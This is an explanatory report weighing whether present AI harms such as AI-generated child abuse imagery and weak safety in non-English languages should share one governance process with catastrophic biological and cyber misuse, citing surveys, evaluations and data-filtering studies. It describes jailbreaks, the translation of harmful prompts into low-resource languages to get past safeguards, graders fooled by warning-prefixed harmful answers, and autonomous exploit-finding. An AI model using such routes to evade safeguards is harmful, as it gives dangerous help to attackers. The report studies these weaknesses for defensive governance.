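# Should present AI harms and catastrophic misuse risks share one governance process?

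## The harms, the steps of governance and the ways to divide them

AI governance uses laws, tests, company rules and public institutions to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, which can write text and software, produce pictures and answer scientific questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more. Because these models have so many users and abilities, the same model can be involved in harms that otherwise have little in common. A government or company that wants to prevent these harms must decide whether the same people, tests and rules should cover them all.

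Present harms are countable harms that AI already causes, such as abuse imagery or unsafe advice to children. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or very large damage, especially through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Child safety

Child safety here means protecting children from AI-generated sexual abuse material, from grooming and from harmful conversations with chatbots. Child sexual abuse material is usually abbreviated to CSAM, whether a camera or a model produced it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove CSAM from the internet, provides regular counts. According to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse, still a small share of all the reports they handle.

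That year, the analysts also found AI companion sites, where users chat with invented characters. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the sites they found offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside the chat. Members of the public had reached the sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media.

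The 2025 total was 14 percent higher than the year before, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. AI videos increased far more, from 13 to 3,440, and often showed real and recognisable children, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Still images have since increased too, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

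These figures count only what reaches one hotline, and even there it has become harder to tell which images are AI-generated. Analysts used to recognise synthetic pictures by their overly polished look, but that sign stopped working in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. In the first half of 2026, children sent 420 reports to Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images from appearing online. These reports were about pictures of themselves that they believed someone had faked. The figure also includes other forms of image editing, as the civil-society project CADE notes in *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, so it may overstate the use of AI. Private conversations between children and chatbots reach no hotline unless somebody reports them.

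### Multilingual reliability

Multilingual reliability means that a model is both as accurate and as safe in other languages as it is in English.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of accuracy in Telugu, a language of southern India, from a joint test by government AI bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. One prompt asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model produced an incomprehensible paragraph that called the man a film star, then switched to English and discussed the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

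In the same exercise, human raters judged whether answers from two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, in ten languages. The share of acceptable answers in every language other than English was within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The gap was wider for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to these prompts only about half the time. The results come from a single run per language, and both models were well behind the leading ones by 2026.

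In newer tests, the gap between English and other languages depends heavily on the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored fourteen models on how consistently they refuse harmful requests. Seven scored lower when Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts were added to the English ones, and three scored slightly higher. For two more, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so their perfect scores don't measure the models' own behaviour in any language. Among speech models, *RedVox* (2026) found unsafe responses to 5.1 percent of English requests and 10.0 percent of requests in other languages, and traced most of the difference to open models, which developers publish for anyone to run.

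Multilingual reliability is a property of the model and should not be listed as a third kind of misuse. The Telugu answer can be useless without anyone intending harm. People who do intend harm can exploit the same weakness, whatever their aim. In a 2023 experiment summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. The share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent. A recent and much smaller test, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, or 9.3 percent. It tested a different model and used machine labelling, so the two results do not measure a trend, but it still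 found a gap between English and the other languages.

A child who confides in a chatbot in Bengali and a criminal who runs a request through a translation program may therefore encounter the same weakness in its safeguards. The evidence is partly indirect. The government exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, but had no category for child sexual abuse or biological weapons. Naphade's prompts cover child sexual abuse and weapons, but his comparison of languages gives only one overall score per model. Still, an organisation that separates child safety from catastrophic misuse has to decide who tests the other languages, and giving the job to either team alone would leave the other team's safeguards untested in those languages.

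### Catastrophic misuse

The risk of catastrophic misuse depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating a textbook page on a virus, but it might give a good deal by telling a beginner why an experiment failed and what to change.

The biological case is unusual because companies acted when there was no weapon and no victim. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. (A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters or access limits.) It remains hard to assess how far the difficulty of obtaining materials would still stop an attacker.

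There is more evidence about cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Harm that a model causes on its own, with no malicious user, falls outside the definition of misuse.

### How the harms compare

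| | Child safety | Multilingual reliability | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | Constantly; one hotline confirms thousands of AI images and videos a year | Whenever people use an affected model in one of its weaker languages | Rare or not yet seen at catastrophic scale; smaller AI-assisted cyberattacks already happen |
| How severe one case is | Grave for the child, who is often recognisable | Often slight; serious where someone relies on the answer for health or legal advice | Mass casualties or very large damage |
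| Whether anyone can count it | Partly: images yes, private conversations hardly | Yes, by putting the same prompts to a model in several languages | Not as events; testers estimate ability and uplift instead |
| Who has the expertise | Hotline analysts, police, child-protection workers | Native speakers who know local law and custom | Security researchers, biologists, intelligence staff |
| How much must stay secret | The images and the victims' identities; totals can be public | Little; most prompts and results can be public | Much: working exploits, laboratory methods, details of what a model got right |

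Organisers are most likely to underrate the row on expertise. Using a second AI model to grade the first one's answers does not fully replace human raters who know the language. When Vij and colleagues checked such a grader, human raters disagreed with it on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones, often because the grader had passed answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. Human raters also needed more than fluency. The Canadian team that rated Cantonese answers found that some prompts no longer tested for malicious use once the team applied the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

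Stakes in the middle column can also be higher than the word "slight" suggests. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, notes that organisations in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries use leading AI systems in health, legal and government work without safety tests in the languages those services use.

The need for secrecy is the biggest practical limit on sharing. The government bodies in the multilingual exercise put their test prompts in a public repository, where any researcher can reuse them. Nobody could do the same with a working exploit, which attackers could use, or with child abuse images, which are illegal and harm the child again each time someone passes them on.

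### The steps of a governance process

"Governance" sounds like one activity. In practice it is at least five, and different people often do them.

1. Scientific assessment: experts gather what researchers know about a harm and judge how certain it is.
2. Testing: developers, outside evaluators or an AI safety or security institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks) measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.
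3. Thresholds and release decisions: a developer decides whether a model can go out and with what protections. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said that it will add protections or withhold the model.
4. Law and incident reporting: legislators set duties and penalties, while companies, hotlines and victims report what has gone wrong.
5. Institutions: governments and companies give the bodies that do all this their mandates, staff and budgets.

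The steps inform one another, and not only in this order, since incident reports feed into the next assessment. But the evidence for the two kinds of harm comes from different steps. Most of what is known about AI-generated CSAM comes from the fourth step, after the images exist. Waiting that long would be far too late for a biological weapon, so the evidence has to come from the second step, before release, and is therefore less certain. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. A process that allows action only after incidents have been counted will work tolerably well for child safety but will fail for catastrophic misuse.

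### Three ways to divide the work

A single process uses one body or procedure to assess, test or regulate present harms and catastrophic misuse together. Separate tracks assign the two to different bodies or procedures, each with its own mandate. In a mixed arrangement, some steps or resources are shared, and specialist teams or bodies keep the rest.

Because the steps are distinct, an organisation can combine the harms at one step and separate them at another. The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers security and child safety in one assessment, as parts of two of its seven domains. A government that relies on that assessment can still send biological testing to a secure laboratory and leave abuse imagery with the police and a hotline. It could instead commission two scientific assessments and have one office collect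 reports of every kind of incident.

A single step can be partly shared and partly separate. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages on one software platform and wrote one guide for the raters, while each participating institute judged the results in one to three languages. A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), applied a similar method to AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in one programme, and its English test data was translated into eight other languages. The institutes shared translation, software and instructions, but left judgement to people who knew the language. Neither exercise shows that the same sharing would work for material that has to stay secret.

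### Why "near-term" and "long-term" no longer fit

An older vocabulary divides these harms by timing, with abuse imagery and unreliable answers as "near-term" problems and catastrophic misuse as a "long-term" one. The labels also suggest that catastrophic misuse is less urgent.

Cyber misuse no longer fits this scheme. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) places the company's model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers and governments have to deal with this ability now, even though it is not itself a catastrophe.

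The quality of the evidence also does not follow the division between present harms and long-term risks. Bengio and colleagues list harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as risks with robust empirical evidence, and contrast them with risks that researchers know mainly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. By that standard, the evidence on cyberattacks is closer to the evidence on abuse imagery than to the evidence on some other risks that people call long-term. The threat to child safety is also still changing, and a regulator who planned in 2024 for 13 AI-generated abuse videos a year would have been badly unprepared for 2025.

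"Present" and "catastrophic" are better terms because they refer to what has happened and how bad it could get, but some cases are still hard to classify. A gang that uses a model to break into one company's network causes a present harm. If it uses the same skill to attack a power grid, the result may be a catastrophe. The two cases can look identical while the model is helping to write the exploit, so anyone who divides the work between two bodies has to specify in advance which one responds.

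## Arguments for one process and for separate tracks

### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

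The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) replied to the letter on 31 March, when more than 2,000 people had signed it. Its researchers agreed with parts of the letter, including a call for watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but objected that the signatories worried about imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. DAIR wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products produce. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

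The extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, followed on 30 May. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial.

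*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected the critics' objections. Some called the risks speculative, and some said the warnings diverted attention from real harms or fed hype about AI. Others suspected a tactic to hinder regulation. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thought the statement was an attempt to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

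Commentators came to call the two sides AI ethics and AI safety, and much of the later argument about governance uses those names, though they match present harms and catastrophic misuse only loosely. The letter's "digital minds" were systems that might escape human control, which is a different danger from a person using a model to build a weapon. DAIR's list was mostly about labour and power, and only its item on synthetic media covers abuse imagery. The objection that a risk is speculative also applies more to predictions of extinction than to AI-assisted cyberattacks, which already happen. Most of the general arguments below come from people who had the 2023 dispute in mind, so each needs checking against the harms that a governance process would handle.

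### Arguments for one process

The simplest argument for one process is that the same companies build the models that give unsafe advice to children and the models that might help an attacker. Audits, disclosure duties and liability rules apply to a company or a model as a whole. One process could therefore deal with both kinds of harm, and separate processes would duplicate much of the work.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, offer the most practical material for the one-process argument, although they do not propose a single body. They list policies that both sides could support for their own reasons: more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure what models do, independent auditors overseen by a public board, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure of training data and internal test results, and clear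 liability. They add that the list is not a complete agenda for governing AI.

Harms with a common source may need different remedies. An auditor examining one company for both harms still needs two kinds of specialist. Some of the harm also occurs far from the developer. For instance, a child-safety regulator acting against AI companion sites has to deal with the sites' operators and the platforms that carry their advertisements, neither of which has a role in testing for biological uplift.

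Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a philosophical version of the argument in *What Is AI Safety?* They defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice people in the field often use "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They want practice to follow the broad definition because it shows how the central and marginal topics connect and makes people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They conclude that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms should work together more closely, and that political discussions of AI safety should include both.

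This is a good argument about who should take part in the discussion, but it doesn't settle who should do the work. Surgeons and epidemiologists both belong to medicine, yet they don't need to follow the same procedures. Judging efforts on their merits could even favour separation if specialist teams prevent more harm.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that lawmakers don't have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, because regulating either prepares for the other. Once a law on present harms exists, amending it to meet a new threat is easier than writing a new law. If that law makes the government screen models before release, regulators also get a chance to spot dangerous systems. Fear of catastrophe, in turn, can win over legislators who care little about discrimination or privacy. The paper's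 example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. A team that checks for toxic answers also learns how easily users can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.

The example is weaker than it looks because a red team can recognize a toxic answer by reading it, but needs a biologist to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. The three lawyers also see little reason to expect work on one category of risk to impede work on another, but their only support is the claim that a political culture alert to one risk will be open to others. People concerned with different risks can also disagree about whether a shared measure's effects are good. The lawyers count it as a benefit that rules on immediate harms might discourage open-source development, which is hard to regulate. Some researchers on the ethics side would count that as a loss,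 because they regard open models as a protection against dependence on a few companies. The lawyers' argument still supports laws that legislators can extend, but separate agencies could apply such laws just as well as a single agency could.

A more ambitious argument links the harms causally. Small harms that nobody deals with damage public information, trust and institutions, which leaves society less able to prevent a catastrophe or cope with one. Avoiding catastrophe therefore requires work on the small harms too. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted by Sætra and Danaher, made a version of this argument in response to the extinction statement. He said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating existing trends such as inequality and the loss of reliable information. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest placing today's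 algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum, along which people gradually lose power and agency.

Nobody in this debate has measured the causal link, and for some pairs of harms it is hard to see one. More abuse images, for example, do not make a pathogen easier to grow. Weak safeguards in some languages do connect the harms, but they are a technical fault unrelated to social decline. Even if the causal link is real, it is a reason to handle small harms well, which a separate child-safety agency with enough staff could do.

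Arnold and Toner's main argument is that people who agree that AI needs regulation, and who have the same opponents, would win more politically if they stopped fighting each other. When they wrote, members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had made little progress, and technology companies and investors were lobbying against any controls. A manifesto popular among investors listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

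Some of the proposed allies refuse to cooperate. Sætra and Danaher report that the linguist Emily Bender has said people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect the first group's outlook to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would ever rank risks together with the other side. They see a better, though perhaps slim, chance in a proposal by Stix and Maas that the camps cooperate in a few areas where their concerns overlap, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people adopt a common rule without resolving their different reasons for it.

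Such agreements are more useful for passing a law than for running an agency. A coalition can vote for independent audits without deciding what the auditors should look for first. The agency that hires the auditors has to decide, which makes the reasons that everyone had set aside relevant again.

### Arguments for separate tracks

The case for separate tracks usually begins with the argument that judging a harm well takes specialist knowledge. Specialists in abuse imagery cannot judge a claim about pathogens, and pathogen specialists cannot judge abuse imagery, so if one body rules on both, people will sometimes decide matters they don't understand. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) supports bringing the two fields together, but it also describes how their methods and standards differ. Safety researchers rely on attacking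 models to provoke failures, while ethics researchers audit systems along with the people and institutions around them, and the two sets of standards hardly overlap. Engineers also complain that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to turn into a change in a model.

Sætra and Danaher answer that risk managers routinely deal with very different dangers together. They use a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. Human extinction through runaway AI might be rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, while discrimination by automated systems would be far more likely and less severe. The manager then chooses whether to tolerate each risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher imagine a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether a carbon-intensive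 business can survive. A competent board plans for both, and its responses should be proportionate to each risk and fit together.

The matrix works only if someone can fill it in. Sætra and Danaher call their own placements hypothetical and concede that existential threats are often extremely difficult to identify and evaluate. Catastrophic misuse is somewhat easier to evaluate because testers can measure what a model helps people to do, but those measurements don't give the probability of an attack. Some critics reject the exercise itself because they regard the choice of which risks to include as political and think that a table of numbers hides that choice. A shared matrix can at least keep rare and common dangers on the same agenda, though people who know each harm would still have to supply the entries.

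Breadth can also weaken attention and responsibility. Hung (2025) wrote *Breaking Down AI Safety* after the AI Action Summit in Paris, one of a series of international meetings whose scope had widened each time. He argues that people at these meetings mean different things by "AI safety", and that when an agenda covers everything, they state their concerns without engaging with one another's, so the discussion stays shallow. He therefore wants specialised groups with narrow subjects. The same reasoning applies to a single agency, where progress on one harm can hide neglect of another if the director answers for all of them.

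Hung proposes keeping the broad meetings but adding specialised tracks that include governments, companies, academics and civil society. The results would feed back into the general discussion. This is a mixed arrangement in the terms used here. His claim about shallow discussion is plausible, but it is an observer's judgement because he reports no comparison of broad and narrow meetings.

Separate tracks also blur responsibility where their work overlaps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two groups divide the work cleanly, both can overlook problems they share. Software exploits and tests in other languages are the obvious candidates to be missed.

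Another argument for separate tracks is that a single process could delay action on present harms. Almost everyone agrees that AI-generated abuse imagery is intolerable, while experts disagree about how likely AI is to help someone cause a pandemic. If a shared process acts only when its members agree on everything, measures to protect children would have to wait until the experts agreed about pandemics. Hung makes this point more generally, recommending that we start with smaller problems, where people can agree sooner, and build a wider framework from the results.

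But a single body can issue rules on abuse imagery one year and set its biological thresholds the next. Under an agreement of the kind that Stix and Maas propose, its members could support the same rules for different reasons. Delay is a real danger when one vote covers the whole package, as with a large bill in a legislature, because opponents of any part can then hold up the rest. With separate tracks, politicians who have dealt with the harm the public cares more about may feel that they have dealt with AI, and the chance to act on the other harm may pass.

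Most of these arguments depend on whether specialists from the two sides can work together. Two studies of published research give some idea of how often they have.

### How far apart the researchers are

In a March 2026 paper, later revised, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 research papers collected up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the other 1,780 came from an earlier collection, which they extended with work, including preprints, by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

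A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines the concerns and methods of both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The researchers left out 19 papers that had no full text online.

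| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Puts both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on a shared problem and is open about the disagreements | 59 |
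| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

The 95.4 percent figure shows that joint work is rare, but not that 95 percent of researchers are avoiding each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scoring also includes papers that have no reason to mention the other field. For example, a paper on how a robot handles noisy images counts as disengaged from AI ethics. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

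Ethics papers confront the other field more often than safety papers do (1.48 against 0.34 percent). Safety papers more often put the two sets of concerns side by side (2.71 against 1.36 percent) or bridge them (2.14 against 1.19 percent). The numbers of papers are small, but a safety institute that invites ethics researchers to join its process should expect some of them to dispute its premises.

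The researchers also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss, and found a good deal in common. Both fields study the following problems:

- models whose workings nobody can explain
- systems built to the wrong specification
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- models that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

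Ethics and safety researchers often study the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers ask where training data came from to hold someone accountable for stolen or abusive material, while safety researchers ask because the data affects what a model can do. On open models, ethics papers tend to discuss liability, while safety papers tend to discuss misuse. Both fields also work on how to teach a system human values, audit it and stop people from jailbreaking it.

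That overlap has produced little joint technical work. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness and adversarial resilience (how well a model withstands deliberate attack), although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The fields meet mainly over values, namely whose preferences a model should follow and who should decide. The lack of joint work on robustness is unfortunate for a process that has to stop models from producing abuse imagery and from helping with weapons, because resistance to attack matters for both.

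Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name five areas where more joint work could begin. The most promising for governance is the question of what an evaluation proves. About three quarters of the papers that deal with both fields discuss it, whichever side they come from. They also recommend studying how safeguards designed for one purpose affect another, combining the technical work on open models, examining the safety of many AI systems acting together, and bringing public oversight into the race between developers. They argue for joint work only on shared problems, not for merging the two communities, and they allow that keeping the communities apart may preserve useful differences in how people think.

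The classification deserves some caution. The two researchers themselves checked the model's decisions on all 172 papers it had first placed in one of the three rare modes and on 100 it had classified as disengaged. Initial agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the final figures do not come from independent judges. A sample of 100 could also miss a small but important error rate. If 2 percent of the disengaged papers were really bridging papers, that would be about 67 papers, more than the whole bridging group. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the detailed coding behind the five proposals, and nobody compared its work with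 an independent reading. The collection also leaves out blogs, social media and the influence of funders.

Roytburg and Miller studied the same division by looking at co-authorship. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords with the help of a language model, and mapped the network of 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields were also further apart in the network than chance would explain. Of the safety-ethics author pairs, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

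Their more dramatic finding, that a few people connect the fields, is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists generally collaborate. In addition, 51 percent of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

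Both studies find separation even though they count different things, which makes the finding more credible. Neither looked at a government agency. Academics choose their co-authors and gain little from working outside their speciality, whereas an agency can assign a child-protection analyst and a security researcher to the same case. Anyone setting up a single process should expect to find few ready-made teams, and would have to allow time and money to create them.

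### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In a 2023 comment that Sætra and Danaher cite, the computer scientist Mark Riedl argued that research money and attention are limited. If so, each headline about extinction might reduce concern for harms that are already happening, an effect that can be tested directly. That effect would be a reason to keep catastrophic risks out of any process that also covers harms to children.

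*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how large their impact would be.

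In the first study, headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Only the second study suggested that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. Participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051 after correction for the number of tests). In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in that study also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

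This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

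The experiments cannot show what happens to budgets. A participant can give every harm a high rating, but a minister who pays for a biosecurity laboratory has less to spend on something else. Participants also rated the harms after reading five headlines once, while the critics feared the effect of months of coverage on legislators and funders. The headlines were about existential risk, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would weigh abuse imagery against a biological attack.

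*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't...*, a late 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses funding more directly. Written by someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, it looked for signs that organisations working on present harms had suffered after that spring. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. DAIR also received a new grant that month, larger per year than its last. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as newer fears.

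At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. They chose separate tracks, which could help people affected by present harms only if those other processes and governments addressed those harms.

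The essay calls each piece of evidence weak. Grants take months to arrange, so foundations may have settled some of them before the extinction statement appeared, and nobody knows what they would have given without it. Social justice charities are also the funders least likely to switch to biosecurity. Neither the grants nor the experiments show whether the two kinds of work compete for staff and money inside a public agency.

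Attention to present harms may even increase attention to catastrophic risks, a possibility the critics of 2023 did not consider. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that the results support this. Campaigners against catastrophe might therefore gain from campaigning alongside those who work on present harms. However, this support may not extend to catastrophic risks, since a voter who wants chatbots to stop harming teenagers may not want to fund a laboratory that tests whether models can help with biological weapons.

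## Whether the same safeguards work against each harm

If one safeguard could stop a model from producing abuse imagery and from helping with a weapon, a single team could build it and a single regulator could inspect it. Developers apply safeguards at several points, from choosing training data to setting the terms of release, and how far the same safeguards work against both harms varies between those points.

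Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that child safety needs its own methods. Ordinary safety research relies on collecting examples of a harm and provoking a model into producing it, but US law forbids both for child sexual abuse material. Developers can obtain digital fingerprints of known images but, with narrow exceptions, not the images themselves. Hotlines can hold the images but cannot use a model to generate new ones. Only the police may do both. Kale and colleagues accept that many harms pose the same core technical problems, such as cleaning datasets and filtering content. Several of them work for Thorn, a child-protection organisation that supplies detection software to companies, so they have an interest in specialised tools, but the legal limits are real and affect almost every safeguard.

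### Filtering training data

Developers can filter training data to remove unwanted material before a model learns from it. The main tool for known CSAM is perceptual hash matching, which OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* describes as making a digital fingerprint of an image or video. The developer compares each picture's fingerprint with a list made from known abuse images, so the company doesn't need copies of the abuse images themselves. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends lists from the IWF and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives CSAM reports from American companies. It also recommends using classifiers, models that sort material into categories, to find images that are on no list.

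Such scans can cover huge datasets but make many mistakes. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web and removed 1,098,047 of them from its training data as possible CSAM. Human review later confirmed 4,376, which means 99.6 percent were false alarms. Losing a million innocent pictures out of billions hardly affects a model, but the false alarms were a problem for the hotline because Amazon had reported every item. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports related to generative AI that year, including 1.1 million from Amazon that contained nothing investigators could act on. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it had withdrawn the false reports and improved its filter.

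In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a similar pipeline to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and stayed in the dataset. A classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples could then review the rest and return the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model on this dataset.

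The team trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about one in twelve. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They did no better than chance on one of two sets of questions about hazardous biology.

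Both pipelines first compare material against a list, which takes little compute, and leave the difficult cases to a classifier, so the same engineers could run both. But one list contains fingerprints of particular images that someone has already judged to be abuse, while the other contains words like "pathogen" that also appear in many harmless articles.

Filtering out too much material also does more harm in biology than it does with CSAM. Hardly anyone outside the hotlines and the police has a lawful use for CSAM, so a developer can remove anything doubtful. But doctors, students and vaccine researchers need much of the text that a biology filter catches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such knowledge in a separate database and give its model access only when serving trusted users, an arrangement no company could offer customers for abuse images.

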